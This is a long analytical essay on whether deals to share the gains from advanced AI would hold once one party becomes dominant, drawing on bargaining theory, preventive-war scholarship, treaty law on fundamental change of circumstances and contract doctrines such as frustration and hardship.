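Forethought's calculation of a deal's value assumes that both sides will keep it. The same numbers can be used to work out when the winner would keep it, although the paper does not do this. Suppose A and B agreed to split 10,000 units equally, and A is now more powerful. A holds 5,000 units and could try to seize all 10,000, but the attempt has a probability r of failing and leaving A with 1.

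With logarithmic utility, complying is worth about 3.7 to A and cheating is worth 4(1 − r), so A complies if the risk r is at least 7.5%. The same caution that led A to sign makes it reluctant to gamble with what it has. With linear utility, A complies only if the risk is at least about 50%.

A 7.5% risk of failure is enough to deter A only if failure is ruinous. If a failed attempt left A with 1,000 units instead of 1, the risk would have to be about 30%, even with logarithmic utility. The more decisive A's advantage, the smaller the risk of failure. If there is no risk, A gains by taking the other 5,000, however cautious it is.

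The people who decide may also have less to lose than their country. Powell describes a ruling faction that chooses war because victory would improve its chances of staying in power, even though a settlement would leave the country richer. A leader who expects to lose office for honouring the agreement might accept a much larger risk than the calculation suggests.

### If this is right, why are preventive wars rare?

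A *preventive war* is one that a state starts because it expects to become weaker relative to its rival. Many states have declined without starting one, which seems to be a problem for the theory that expected decline leads to war.

Scholars disagree about how common preventive wars are. Fearon quotes A. J. P. Taylor's claim that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as one. He also cites Jack Levy, who argues that preventive motives are rarely enough to cause a war by themselves. On 1914, Fearon is closer to Levy. German leaders accepted a serious risk of war with Russia, but they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down. In his account, fear of Russia's growth made them more willing to take that risk.

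In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, about the burden of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely. He thought the United States might have to consider whether its duty to future generations required it to start a war at the best available moment, though it never did. Powell uses the letter to illustrate that a state may have a motive for war because permanent deterrence can cost more than fighting. This motive differs slightly from fear of a rival's growing strength, but the two can easily occur together, since a rival that is growing stronger will also cost more to deter.

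The theory has weaknesses. Powell, in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, admits that the power shifts the theory requires seem suspiciously large, because a state that is falling behind can offset part of the change by spending more on weapons. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object that the theory does not explain how fighting could solve the problem unless one side is destroyed. This gap is serious because many wars end in a settlement, and the parties could have the same reasons to distrust it as they had to distrust a deal before the war.

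Still, the model predicts that preventive wars will often be a bad idea. In the earlier case, where A's chance of winning will rise from 0.3 to 0.9, B attacks only if war would destroy less than about a third of all future income. A nuclear war would probably destroy far more than that. B also has to think the shift is likely. If A's chance will either jump to 0.9 or stay at 0.3, B attacks only if it puts the probability of the jump above about 52%.

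Patell and Guest make a similar point about AI. A rival of the United States might doubt that AI can produce a decisive strategic advantage, that the United States is about to get one, or that the United States would use one to threaten the rival's survival. The rival might also expect to catch up later. Each of these beliefs weakens the case for attacking.

Patell and Guest note that researchers differ widely on how likely such a war is. The LessWrong post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's argument to AI and finds a significant risk of war before one state develops superintelligence. War seems most plausible if governments come to expect a sudden and permanent American or Chinese lead. It would also be more plausible if they could stop the leader by means much less destructive than nuclear war. Otherwise, the historical record suggests that fear of decline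 is more likely to worsen a crisis than to start a war on its own.

Preventive wars are rare, but that should not reassure B much. A state too afraid of war to attack before the shift will probably also be too afraid to fight over a broken agreement afterwards. It will usually accept worse terms, so a count of preventive wars misses the deals that a shift in power undid without a war.

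## When treaty law releases a state

A state that has outgrown a treaty would usually rather leave it lawfully than break it. Its most tempting argument is that too much has changed since it signed. Lawyers call this *rebus sic stantibus*, roughly "while things stay as they are", or in modern terms a *fundamental change of circumstances*. If a rise in power counted as such a change, state A could become more powerful than state B and then leave their agreement without violating it.

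### From the Black Sea to Vienna

Thomas Aquinas thought that changed circumstances could excuse a person from a promise, and Alberico Gentili applied this idea to international agreements in the sixteenth century. Later writers were more cautious about it. *Termination of Maritime Boundaries Due to a Fundamental Change of Circumstances* (Árnadóttir, 2016) counts Hugo Grotius among the doctrine's opponents, but *A Renaissance of the Doctrine of Rebus Sic Stantibus?* (Kulaga, 2019) quotes a passage in which he says a state is released from a contract that would ruin it.

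The best-known early test came in 1870. The 1856 Treaty of Paris, which followed Russia's defeat in the Crimean War, barred Russia from keeping a war fleet on the Black Sea. With France losing a war against Prussia, the Russian foreign minister, Prince Gorchakov, announced that Russia no longer considered itself bound by those clauses. His evidence of changed circumstances was thin. He complained that foreign warships had passed through the Turkish straits, but Bederman (1988), in *The 1871 London Declaration, Rebus Sic Stantibus and A Primitivist View*, counts only nine, one of them Russian, apart from light vessels with permission to pass. Gorchakov also cited the creation of Romania, which had no navy.

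Lord Granville, the British foreign secretary, objected to Russia deciding the matter alone, since nobody should be the judge in their own case. He did not argue about whether the clauses were fair. The powers met in London, and in January 1871 they declared it "an essential principle of the law of nations" that no state could free itself from a treaty, or change its terms, without the other parties' consent. Two months later they signed a new treaty that gave Russia what it wanted.

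One French lawyer called the conference a "diplomatic comedy", and John Stuart Mill thought the answer was to make treaties for limited periods. Russia was legally released by consent, but the other states consented largely because none of them was prepared to fight for the clauses, so this was renegotiation under pressure. The League of Nations repeated the London Declaration almost word for word in 1935, after Germany had announced that it was rearming, but this didn't stop Germany.

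When the International Law Commission drafted general rules on treaties in the 1960s, it kept the doctrine because a state stuck in an intolerable treaty with no legal exit might simply break the law. But the Commission also worried about abuse. Its commentary in the *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties* points out that international circumstances are always changing, so a state can easily claim that a treaty no longer applies. The result was Article 62 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*.

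### The conditions in Article 62

The drafters worded the rule negatively. A party may *not* end a treaty because of a fundamental change unless it meets a series of conditions:

1. The change affects circumstances that existed when the parties made the treaty.
2. The change is fundamental.
3. The parties did not foresee it.
4. Those circumstances were an essential basis of the parties' consent.
5. The change radically transforms the extent of the obligations that remain.

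Even then, a party can't use the rule to end a treaty that establishes a boundary, or rely on a change it caused by breaking its own obligations. A party that meets the conditions can suspend the treaty instead of ending it.

At the Vienna conference, Venezuela proposed rewording the article positively, so that a party could end a treaty if the conditions were met. *Fundamental Change of Circumstances* (Schwelb, 1969) reports that Venezuela withdrew the proposal after other states objected that it would turn the exception into the rule. The Dutch delegate complained that nobody could be sure what words like "fundamental" and "radically" meant. These words are imprecise, but every legal system uses words like them, and courts have since given them some content.

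The United States has signed the Convention but never ratified it. However, the International Court of Justice treats Article 62 as in many respects a statement of customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the Convention.

**Unforeseen change.** In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to build a system of locks on the Danube to generate electricity. Hungary suspended and then abandoned the project, as Köböl-Benda describes in *Gabcikovo Nagymaros Project Case Judgment 25 Years On*. In 1992 it declared the treaty at an end, arguing that communism had collapsed, the project had become less profitable, scientists had learned more about the environmental risks, and environmental law had developed.

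In *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project (Hungary/Slovakia)* (1997), the International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's plea of a fundamental change of circumstances. It held that the progress of environmental knowledge was not completely unforeseen in 1977, and that the treaty let the parties adjust the project as they learned more. This part of Hungary's case failed because Hungary could have expected scientists to learn something, even though it could hardly have known exactly what they would think in 1992.

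An earlier draft of Article 62 excluded changes only if the parties had both foreseen them and provided for their consequences in the treaty. The Commission later dropped the second requirement without explaining why, though Schwelb suggests that a debate among its members may be the reason. Milan Bartoš of Yugoslavia warned that strong states would pressure weak ones into accepting clauses under which no change could ever affect the treaty. Humphrey Waldock, who prepared the drafts, thought parties should be free to make their own arrangements for changes they foresaw.

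Schwelb finds Waldock's view more convincing. He concludes that Article 62 does not apply when a clause shows that the parties foresaw the particular change that occurred. A vaguer clause about change in general leaves more room for argument. (Read literally, the article restricts only *unforeseen* changes, so a party could freely invoke a foreseen one. Schwelb notes that nobody intended this, but the wording survived into the final text.)

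**An essential basis of consent.** After the Napoleonic Wars, the European powers created customs-free zones in the French countryside around Geneva so that the city could trade with its surroundings. Geneva had no customs duties at the time. Switzerland introduced federal duties in 1849, and France eventually argued that this change had removed the basis for the zones. In the *Free Zones* case of 1932, the Permanent Court of International Justice found that France had not shown that the powers created the zones *because* Geneva had no duties. The International Law Commission notes that the court then declined to decide whether the doctrine of changed circumstances was part of international law at all.

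Hungary also failed to meet this condition. The International Court of Justice held that the political and economic systems of 1977 were not closely enough linked to the purpose of a joint investment in a dam, whose electricity a market economy could use as well as a socialist one.

The plea was more successful in *Racke*, which the European Court of Justice decided in 1998. The European Community had suspended a trade agreement with Yugoslavia in 1991 because of the war there. Racke, a German company that imported Yugoslav wine, received a bill for the higher duties and argued that the suspension was illegal. The court upheld the suspension because the cooperation had depended on peace in Yugoslavia and on institutions able to carry it out. This is the closest the plea has come to clear success in court, but the ruling was limited. The Community had suspended the agreement rather than ended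 it, and a European court was reviewing a European decision, asking only whether the Community had made a *manifest* error in applying the rule.

Kulaga notices a tension between these two conditions, and few changes will satisfy both. The circumstances must be so closely tied to the treaty's purpose that they were clearly essential, but not so prominent that the parties should have foreseen them changing.

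**Radically transformed obligations.** *Fisheries Jurisdiction* is the case that comes closest to a dispute about technology. In 1961 Britain accepted Iceland's 12-mile fishing zone, and Iceland agreed that either country could ask the International Court to settle a dispute about any further extension of the zone. Iceland later announced a 50-mile zone and refused to appear when Britain sued. Iceland argued that fishing techniques had changed and that its vital interests were at stake.

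In 1973 the court held that the 1961 agreement still gave it jurisdiction. It said a change releases a state only if it makes performance "something essentially different" from what the state undertook. More powerful trawlers might well have transformed the fishing industry, but Iceland wanted to escape a duty to go to court, and the trawlers had not made that duty any harder to perform. The dispute was also exactly the kind the two countries had expected when they agreed to the court's jurisdiction.

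The exception for boundary treaties is wide, but its limits are not entirely clear. Árnadóttir argues that it protects only the borders of sovereign territory, so states could reopen a line dividing fishing zones if an island used to fix that line disappeared. In its 1978 *Aegean Sea* judgment, the International Court of Justice took the view that the exception also covers seabed boundaries. A similar question could arise over a treaty that divided up mining areas on the Moon, where the Outer Space Treaty bars states from claiming territory.

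The exception for a party's own breach is easier to apply. If A and B agreed to limit their computing power, and A pulled ahead by secretly exceeding the limit, A could not rely on its lead as a change of circumstances.

### How often the plea works

Kulaga quotes a description of the doctrine as "a car that has never left the garage", which is close to the truth in court. The International Law Commission found in 1966 that national courts had often recognised the doctrine but had always rejected pleas based on it, and the International Court of Justice has never allowed a state to terminate a treaty on this ground.

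The doctrine has been more useful outside court. In August 1941, before entering the war, the United States suspended a convention on how heavily merchant ships could be loaded. Eight Latin American parties agreed to the suspension, and apparently nobody protested. *Treaties and Changed Circumstances (Rebus Sic Stantibus)* (Lissitzyn, 1967) surveys this and several similar episodes. In all of them, the governments that invoked changed circumstances managed to stop or limit their performance of the treaty, but they were less successful at persuading others that they were entitled to.

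Some later cases were equally uncontroversial. The Philippines accepted that East Germany's disappearance was a fundamental change that affected their trade agreement. In 2001 Poland invoked its new constitution to end several cultural agreements from the communist era, and most of the other parties agreed or didn't object. These cases are weak evidence of what would happen if the other side had a lot to lose.

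B would have a lot to lose, so it would object. Under the Vienna Convention, a state that wants to end a treaty must notify the other parties and normally wait at least three months. If another party objects, the parties must seek a peaceful solution. But nothing guarantees B a judgment, because neither the United States nor China accepts the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. Unless the treaty itself sent disputes to a tribunal, A would probably stop performing and B would keep insisting that A had no right to stop, which is the outcome Lissitzyn describes.

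### Other ways out

A **withdrawal clause** can make all of this unnecessary. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited the defences that the United States and the Soviet Union could build against each other's missiles. Article XV allowed either to leave on six months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject had jeopardised its supreme interests. The United States gave notice in December 2001, saying that a number of states and other groups had acquired weapons of mass destruction, and left the treaty in June 2002.

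Some commentators describe this as a case of fundamental change. Kulaga thinks it was an ordinary use of the withdrawal clause, because the American note followed the clause's wording and its notice period. This seems right, since the clause let each party judge its own supreme interests. The United States did not have to show that the events were unforeseen or that its obligations had been transformed.

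Many other modern treaties are almost as easy to leave. The International Law Commission describes a common pattern in which a treaty runs for five or ten years and then continues until a party gives six or twelve months' notice. Some treaties, though, bind a state long after it leaves. A state that leaves the Energy Charter Treaty must keep protecting existing foreign investments for twenty years. Article 62 is unlikely to shorten that period, since the Energy Charter's *Sunset Clause (Article 47 of the ECT) in relation to Article 62* accepts a plea under that article only in exceptional circumstances.

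**Impossibility** is narrower still, because Article 61 covers only the permanent disappearance or destruction of something indispensable to carrying out the treaty. The Commission's examples are an island that sinks, a river that dries up and a dam that is destroyed. Hungary argued that an environmentally acceptable joint investment had permanently disappeared, but the International Court answered that the treaty gave the parties the means to adjust the project. A would have an even weaker case, because the resources it promised to share would be more plentiful than ever.

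Some governments asked the Commission what should happen if a treaty ended through impossibility or changed circumstances after one party had received its benefits. The Commission admitted that this could raise fairness problems but decided not to write a general rule. The lack of a rule matters for any deal in which B makes its concessions early. If B gave up its own AI programme for ten years in return for a later share of A's gains, A would have received most of what it wanted by the time it tried to leave the deal.

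**Coercion** under Article 52 can release the weaker party. The Commission limited the article to unlawful threats or uses of force, though some members wanted it to cover other pressure, such as a threat to "strangle the economy" of a country. Some lawyers doubted that the article was useful, because a threat strong enough to make a state sign a treaty can usually make it comply. The Commission replied that the state might later escape the threat, and that treating the treaty as void from the start would let it decide on equal terms what to do. So if A threatened to invade unless B accepted 10% instead of 50%, the new deal would be void and B could still rely on the old one.

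### Old words and new technology

Courts can sometimes keep an old treaty useful by interpreting it to cover things that did not exist when it was written. An 1839 treaty gave Belgium a transport route across Dutch territory to Germany, and the route became a railway known as the Iron Rhine. After the line fell out of use, Belgium wanted to reopen it for modern trains. In 2005 an arbitral tribunal held that Belgium's right extended to the new technology needed to run the line, because otherwise the treaty would no longer serve its purpose. The tribunal also required Belgium to bear much of the cost of protecting the Dutch environment.

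The International Court took a similar approach in *Costa Rica v. Nicaragua* in 2009. An 1858 treaty let Costa Rica navigate the San Juan River for purposes of commerce. Nicaragua argued that "commerce" covered trade in goods but not carrying tourists. The court disagreed, because when parties use a general term in a treaty meant to last a very long time, the court presumes that they expected the term's meaning to develop.

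Both rulings would strengthen B's case if its treaty with A used general words such as "minerals" or "energy". But a tribunal can only update the meaning of a word, not add a promise that nobody made.

The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof uses the term "jurisprudential space junk" for treaties that remain in place after technology has made them ineffective. A and B's treaty might become one if it covered only resources on Earth. Crootof has also argued that customary law can modify a treaty without a formal amendment, as states change what they do and come to regard the new practice as lawful. This might rescue some outdated treaties, but it could also favour A, because a dominant state would have the most influence over the new practice.

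### Applying Article 62 to an AI treaty

Suppose countries A and B sign a treaty to share equally whatever resources advanced AI opens up. A develops the technology first and wants to keep everything. Its lawyers could argue that rough equality between the two countries was an essential basis of the treaty, since A would never have promised half if it had known it would win.

But A promised half because it didn't know which side would win. The treaty insured each side against the other's victory, so it would be strange to call either side's victory unforeseen.

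A would also struggle to show that its obligations had changed. If both sides expected AI to produce 100 units of resources and it produces 10,000, A has to hand over 5,000 instead of 50. But A also keeps 5,000 instead of 50, so giving away half is no more burdensome relative to what A has. A's military strength is even less relevant, because being able to defeat B does not make it harder for A to transfer the resources.

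A would have a better case if what it owed did not depend on what it gained. For example, A might promise to pay for lifetime medical care for everyone now living in B. If AI then produced expensive treatments that let people live to 200, A might have to pay for more than a century longer than anyone had planned. A could plausibly argue that its duty had become essentially different, although B would reply that longer lives were a foreseeable result of better medicine.

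Alternatively, a private company could win the race, and neither government would control what it produces. Government control over the technology might then be an essential basis of the treaty, much as working institutions were in *Racke*. Whether the states could call this unforeseen would depend on when they signed, because people have been discussing the possibility for years.

The same strictness could hold B to a bad bargain. Suppose B promised not to build advanced AI in return for half of the resources on a list, and the listed resources then became worthless. B would have given up its best chance of catching up for almost nothing. But its duty not to build AI would be unchanged, so a tribunal applying the *Fisheries* test might hold B to it. B could reasonably argue that staying out of the race had become far more dangerous than it was at the start, but the doctrine's record in court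 gives B little reason to count on that argument.

### The return of "vital interests"

Some governments have recently claimed a broader right to leave treaties. In 2019 Britain's Attorney General, discussing the arrangements for Northern Ireland after Brexit, told Parliament that a sovereign state could withdraw from a treaty that was no longer compatible with its fundamental interests. In 2016 Russia suspended a plutonium disposal agreement with the United States, citing American sanctions and the expansion of NATO's military presence near its borders. In 2017 a Danish minister defended a law that would let Denmark set aside European asylum rules in a crisis, arguing that states could abandon a treaty that seriously threatened their existence or welfare.

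Kulaga sees these claims as reviving a theory, popular around 1900, that allowed a state to abandon a treaty that endangered its survival or vital development. The theory still has some support in *Fisheries Jurisdiction*, where the International Court described a threat to a state's existence or vital development as the traditional test of whether a change was fundamental.

He replies that a threat to vital interests cannot replace the conditions in Article 62. For example, the change must still be unforeseen and affect an essential basis of the treaty. The drafters called the rule "fundamental change of circumstances" instead of *rebus sic stantibus* to avoid the old theories, and they meant it to be objective. If each state could decide for itself when its vital interests were at stake, a treaty would bind it only as long as the state found it convenient.

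The evidence for a revival is mixed. The Attorney General was speaking in a domestic political debate, and Kulaga warns against reading too much into his words. States can also use vital interests to narrow the plea. In 1968 Soviet Byelorussia suggested limiting it to treaties that were impossible to perform or conflicted with a state's *most* vital interests. Kulaga concludes that recent practice doesn't yet show which use states have in mind. But Russia and Denmark relied on the broader argument to justify real decisions, and other governments could copy them.

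A might try it too, arguing that giving B half of the new resources would let B rebuild its armed forces and threaten A's survival. But this danger existed when A signed, and A accepted it in exchange for protection against losing.

The lawyer Hersch Lauterpacht made a sharper objection in 1933, which Kulaga quotes. He wrote that when states had used changed circumstances as a pretext for breaking treaties, their survival was obviously not at stake, unless one counted every shift in power that let a state ignore a burdensome obligation "with impunity". A's position fits that description, because sharing is no more dangerous to A than it was when A signed, but B can no longer punish A for refusing.

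## When contract law excuses or adapts a promise

A company that has outgrown a contract has a somewhat better chance in court than a state pleading changed circumstances under Article 62. Courts have released many people from contracts after circumstances changed, and a few judges have rewritten the terms, but the party they help has nearly always suffered a loss.

### When a contract loses its purpose

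In June 1902 C. S. Henry agreed to pay £75 for the daytime use of a flat on Pall Mall in London on the two days when King Edward VII's coronation processions were due to pass. The King fell ill and the processions did not take place. Henry could still have used the flat, but he refused to pay the remaining £50, and the owner sued him and lost.

In *Krell v. Henry*, Lord Justice Vaughan Williams (1903) held that both sides had treated the procession as the foundation of the contract for hiring the flat, although the letters setting out the terms never mentioned it. He contrasted the flat with a cab hired for £10 to take someone to Epsom on Derby Day. If the race were cancelled, the passenger would still have to pay, because seeing the race was only his own reason for travelling and any other cab would have done as well. The owner's housekeeper had offered the flat specifically for its view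 of the procession.

*Frustration of purpose* excuses a party when performance is still possible but an event has destroyed the purpose that both sides understood the contract to have. Judge Kincaid applied this rule in *20th Century Lites, Inc. v. Goodman* (1944). Herman Goodman had leased a neon sign for his drive-in restaurant for 36 months, and eleven months later the government imposed a wartime ban on outdoor lighting at night. The leasing company pointed out that people could still read the sign by day, and that Goodman could legally light it then. Kincaid thought these uses were trivial. Goodman had told the company's agent that he wanted a sign for night-time because his restaurant was half hidden on a side street, and he had never lit it in the daytime.

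Frustration can end a contract permanently even when its cause is temporary. The government lifted the ban after about fourteen months, but the court held that the lease had ended rather than been suspended. According to the Daily Journal's *World War 2 era case cited in frustration of purpose doctrine*, a judge found the case the closest precedent for a contract dispute arising from the Covid-19 pandemic.

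A bad bargain is not enough to excuse a promise. In a dispute over another lease, the Supreme Court of California required the "total or nearly total destruction" of the purpose both parties had in mind. In O'Keefe's example, a tenant rents a petrol station and then loses most of his customers because of new traffic rules. He still owes the rent because he can still run it as a petrol station, though only at a substantial loss.

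### When a contract becomes harder to perform

A related American doctrine, *impracticability*, excuses a party when an event makes performance extremely difficult or expensive. The party must not be at fault, and the contract must have rested on the assumption that the event would not happen. O'Keefe lists the traditional cases as the death of someone whose work is essential, the destruction of something essential, and a new law that forbids performance. For example, a builder need not finish repairing a grain elevator that has burned down. Changes in market prices usually do not excuse a party.

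A shipping dispute from the Suez crisis shows how much extra cost a party may have to bear. Egypt nationalised the canal in July 1956 and blocked it in November, after Israel, Britain and France had invaded. A ship carrying American wheat to Iran had to sail around Africa, which lengthened its voyage from 10,000 miles to 13,000. The shipowner wanted the American government to pay for the detour.

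In *Transatlantic Financing Corp. v. United States*, Judge Wright (1966) refused to make the government pay for the detour. It had added about $44,000 to a $306,000 contract, or 14%, too little to make the voyage impracticable. The shipowner had also signed during the crisis and was better placed than the government to judge the risk and insure against it. Wright noted that the shipowner was not asking to cancel the contract, presumably because the price was good, but wanted to keep its profit and have the government absorb the loss.

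The sellers in *Tsakiroglou & Co Ltd v Noblee Thorl GmbH* (1962) had agreed to ship about 300 tons of groundnuts from Sudan to Hamburg. The closure of the Suez Canal lengthened the route from 4,386 miles to 11,137 miles around the Cape of Good Hope, and the sellers shipped nothing. Both sides had expected the ship to go through Suez, but the House of Lords still held the sellers liable because going around the Cape was not a fundamentally different way of doing what they had promised. They owed £5,625 in damages, while the extra freight would have cost at most about £2,250.

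### The price that a court rewrote

In 1967 Alcoa agreed to turn alumina into aluminium for the cable maker Essex until at least the end of 1983. The price started at 15 cents a pound, and part of it followed an index of wholesale prices under a formula that Alcoa had designed with the help of the economist Alan Greenspan. Alcoa hoped for a profit of about four cents a pound and could foresee anything from one to seven cents.

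Then oil prices jumped and new pollution controls made electricity more expensive. Between 1968 and 1978 the index roughly doubled, while the costs it was supposed to track rose more than fivefold. By 1978 Alcoa was losing over ten cents a pound and expected to lose more than $75 million over the rest of the contract. Essex was reselling some of the metal for about 73 cents a pound after paying only 36.

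Judge Teitelbaum (1980), in *Aluminum Co. of America v. Essex Group, Inc*, ruled for Alcoa on grounds of mistake, impracticability and frustration. He then changed the price to

min(ceiling price, max(original formula price, Alcoa's cost + 1 cent)).

The contract already capped the price at 65% of a published aluminium price. If the original formula gave 25 cents a pound, Alcoa's cost was 40 and the cap was 45, Essex would pay 41, which would give Alcoa a one-cent profit. If Alcoa's cost rose to 50, Essex would pay only 45 and Alcoa would lose five cents a pound. One cent was the lowest profit that Alcoa could have foreseen, so Essex kept most of the benefit of its bargain.

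Teitelbaum chose not to cancel the contract because aluminium had become so expensive that cancelling it would have given Alcoa a windfall and deprived Essex of its supply. So Alcoa got help with its losses, but no share of the higher market price.

*Equitable Reformation of Long-Term Contracts* (Zundel, 1982) describes the ruling as a break with courts' traditional reluctance to alter contracts. It has remained a rarity in American law, so few companies could count on a judge to do the same.

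Teitelbaum also discussed whether a party can be excused because of something it could have foreseen. A court that held Gulf Oil to a jet-fuel contract in the 1970s had decided that it can't. Wright had been more willing to excuse a party in that position, because people often leave known risks out of a contract when they can't agree about them or are too busy. Teitelbaum preferred Wright's approach. The difference matters for contracts about AI, because anyone who signs one today will find it hard to claim that powerful AI was unforeseeable.

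### Legal systems that let judges adapt a contract

In 1887 an Englishman living in Russia took out a life insurance policy that would pay 60,000 German marks. Over twenty years he paid premiums worth £2,377. By the time he died in 1922, inflation had reduced the value of 60,000 marks to less than a penny. The policy was still legally binding, but it had become worthless, and an English court held that the insurer owed his family nothing. Teitelbaum, who retells the case, notes that the judges urged the company to pay something anyway as a moral obligation.

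German courts responded to the same inflation by revaluing debts. Their approach grew into a general doctrine, codified in 2002 as section 313 of the German Civil Code. It applies when the circumstances on which a contract was based have changed seriously, and the parties would have made a different contract or none if they had foreseen the change. A party can then demand an adaptation, but only so far as holding that party to the original terms would be unreasonable, given how the contract or the law divides the risks. The disadvantaged party can leave the contract only if adaptation is impossible or unreasonable.

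French law was much stricter for a long time. In 1876 France's highest civil court refused to raise an irrigation fee that had stayed the same since the sixteenth century, though it no longer came close to covering the canal's upkeep. Since 2016, article 1195 of the Civil Code has allowed a party to ask for new terms if an unforeseeable change makes performance excessively onerous and that party had not accepted the risk. The party must keep performing during the talks. If the talks fail, the two sides can jointly ask a judge to adapt the contract. If they can't agree to do that within a reasonable time, either side can ask a judge to revise or end it.

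UNIDROIT, an intergovernmental institute for private law, has published similar rules for international business. They normally apply only if the parties or their arbitrators adopt them. *Hardship* exists when events fundamentally alter the balance of a contract by raising the cost of what a party gives or reducing the value of what it receives. The events must be beyond the disadvantaged party's control, and that party must not have assumed the risk or been reasonably able to take it into account. The disadvantaged party can ask to renegotiate, but asking does not by itself entitle it to stop performing. If the talks fail, a court can end the contract or adapt it to restore the balance.

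These rules could have produced different results in the American cases. A German judge might have cut Goodman's rent until he could turn his lights back on. The French rule would suit Alcoa better than Goodman, because Alcoa's work had become far more expensive while Goodman's rent was no harder to pay than before.

All three systems still leave much room for dispute over who had accepted the risk. A judge's power to adapt a contract most helps a party whose share has become worthless, because ending the contract would leave that party with nothing.

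### Old licences and new media

New technology can also make a contract far more valuable than anyone expected, and the parties may then dispute who owns the increase. Many copyright disputes arose this way, after an artist licensed a work for one medium and somebody later invented another.

In 1939 Igor Stravinsky licensed *The Rite of Spring* to Disney for use in *Fantasia* for $6,000. Disney released the film on video in 1991 and earned hundreds of millions of dollars from it. Boosey & Hawkes, the music publisher that by then held Stravinsky's rights, sued, arguing that the licence did not cover video.

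The licence let Disney record the music "in any manner, medium or form" for use in a motion picture. In *Boosey & Hawkes v. Disney* (1998), a federal appeals court in New York held that this language was broad enough to include video. It placed the burden on the publisher, because a party that wants an exception to the natural meaning of a contract should have written one. The licence also reserved to Stravinsky every right he had not granted, but this didn't help, since it left open which rights those were. (The court sent other parts of the dispute back for trial.)

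Ten years earlier, another federal appeals court had ruled the other way in *Cohen v. Paramount*. A 1969 licence allowed Paramount to use a song in a film and show the film in cinemas and "by means of television". Paramount argued that this included videocassettes because people watch them on a television. The court held that the licence covered broadcasts but not the sale of cassettes, so the song's copyright owner kept the right to license it for them.

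In a similar dispute over books, Random House had contracts giving it the right to publish certain novels "in book form", and it tried to stop a company called Rosetta Books from selling them as e-books. In 2001 a judge refused to halt the sales while the case continued, because the phrase probably did not include e-books. An appeals court upheld the refusal the next year.

Each of these courts mainly interpreted a few words. None tried to work out a fair share of the new revenue, as Teitelbaum did with aluminium. For an agreement about AI, a phrase such as "any technology now known or later developed" could therefore matter more than pages of detail about today's products. But broad wording helps whichever party receives the rights, and Disney, which received them, was the larger and richer party.

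### Why becoming stronger is no excuse

Suppose a small drug company promises a university half the profits from a new medicine in return for the use of the university's laboratories. They expect a profit of $2 million, but the medicine makes a profit of $2 billion. The company now owes the university $1 billion and would like to keep it.

The company has almost no case for impracticability or frustration. It can easily pay, because it has another billion left over, and the contract's purpose, developing a profitable medicine, was achieved. The German rule looks slightly more promising, since the company would surely have offered a smaller share if it had foreseen this success. But a percentage share already settles what happens if profits are unexpectedly large, so it would be hard to call the original terms unreasonable.

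Courts don't count missing a better opportunity as a burden, because a contract would then bind people only until they received a better offer. The company could say that it loses $1 billion by honouring the contract, since it would save that much by breaking it, but everyone who regrets a contract loses something in this sense. Alcoa's case was about as sympathetic as any, and the judge still refused to release it from its contract to sell at the market price.

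A party that has become stronger may still be able to show a loss. For example, suppose company A agrees to buy translations from company B at a fixed price for ten years, and three years later AI can translate almost for free. A claim of frustration would probably fail, because A still gets the translations it ordered and has only overpaid for them, like the tenant of the petrol station. The UNIDROIT rules suit A better, because the value of what it receives has fallen. But A would have to show that it couldn't reasonably have taken cheap AI translation into account when it signed, which is implausible for a recent contract. If A had built the AI system itself, it would also struggle to show that the event was beyond its control.

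The same doctrines may not help a weaker party much when its share has become worthless. Suppose B gives A valuable medical data in return for 10% of the revenue from a particular product, and A abandons that product for a much better one built with the same data. A court might excuse B from any remaining duties, but B has already handed over the data. To share in the new product's revenue, B would need contract wording broad enough to cover it or a judge willing to adapt the contract.

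### O'Keefe's toolkit

Courts will usually enforce what the parties wrote, so the way an agreement is drafted affects whether it can survive advanced AI. O'Keefe explains that contracts have gaps because negotiation takes time and money, people overlook unlikely outcomes, and nobody can be sure how a court will interpret the words. He mainly advises parties to agree now to be bound by certain decisions made later, when people know more, and to limit those decisions in advance.

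He describes five tools for doing this. Suppose a power company, B, is going to build power stations for an AI developer, A, in return for benefits over the next thirty years.

An **option** would let B buy a tenth of A's computing capacity at a fixed price at any time during those thirty years, and A could not withdraw the offer. B would decide later, with far better information, but could only accept or reject the fixed terms. If computing capacity turned out to be worthless, B would not buy it.

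Under the **impossibility doctrines**, which include impracticability and frustration, a judge decides after the event who bears a loss. O'Keefe cites an economic theory by Richard Posner and Andrew Rosenfield that the loss should fall on whichever party was better able to prevent it or insure against it. A would often be that party if its own inventions disrupted the deal.

The parties can write their own version of these doctrines into a *force majeure* clause, which suspends a party's duties when events outside its control prevent it from performing. Such clauses usually require the party to show that it did not cause the event and could not have overcome it with reasonable care. A could therefore hardly rely on one if its own AI system caused the event.

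**Contractual standards** describe a duty in general terms, such as "best efforts", and leave the details for later. They are safest when a court has something to measure performance against. In one book-trade case O'Keefe describes, a court enforced a promise to market books with "due professional skill and competence" because it could look at what other publishers did. In another, a court refused to enforce a promise by an author and a publisher to use their best efforts to agree on a renewal, because it couldn't tell how hard they should have tried. A court could probably enforce A's promise to give B "access on normal commercial terms" while many companies sell AI services, but if A became the only seller, there would be no normal terms to use for comparison.

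**Renegotiation** clauses require the parties to discuss new terms after a specified event. A model oil and gas contract from Qatar, for example, required talks to preserve the contract's "economic equilibrium" if a new law harmed the contractor's finances. That aim limits what either side can reasonably demand. But some tribunals have held that a duty to negotiate does not require the parties to agree, so a party that bargains in good faith without reaching a deal has not broken the contract.

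**Third-party decision** fills this gap. An independent expert can settle a technical question, such as how much a machine is worth, quickly and cheaply. But if the loser ignores the decision, the winner usually has to go to court or arbitration to enforce it. An arbitral award is directly enforceable, and an international treaty helps with enforcement abroad. The parties can also appoint a dispute board, typically a panel of three experts, at the start of a project to follow it as it develops. Because its members already know the project, a board may be the best choice if AI progress is very fast.

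O'Keefe's report also advises that it is safer for the parties to name an institution that will choose an expert than to name a particular expert years in advance. By the time they need her, she may have died, retired or gone to work for one of them, so this advice matters more the longer a deal lasts.

These tools work best together. For example, B could have an option to demand renegotiation once A's revenue passed a certain level, with a standard to guide the talks and an arbitrator to set the terms if the talks failed.

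### Could the stronger party exploit flexible terms?

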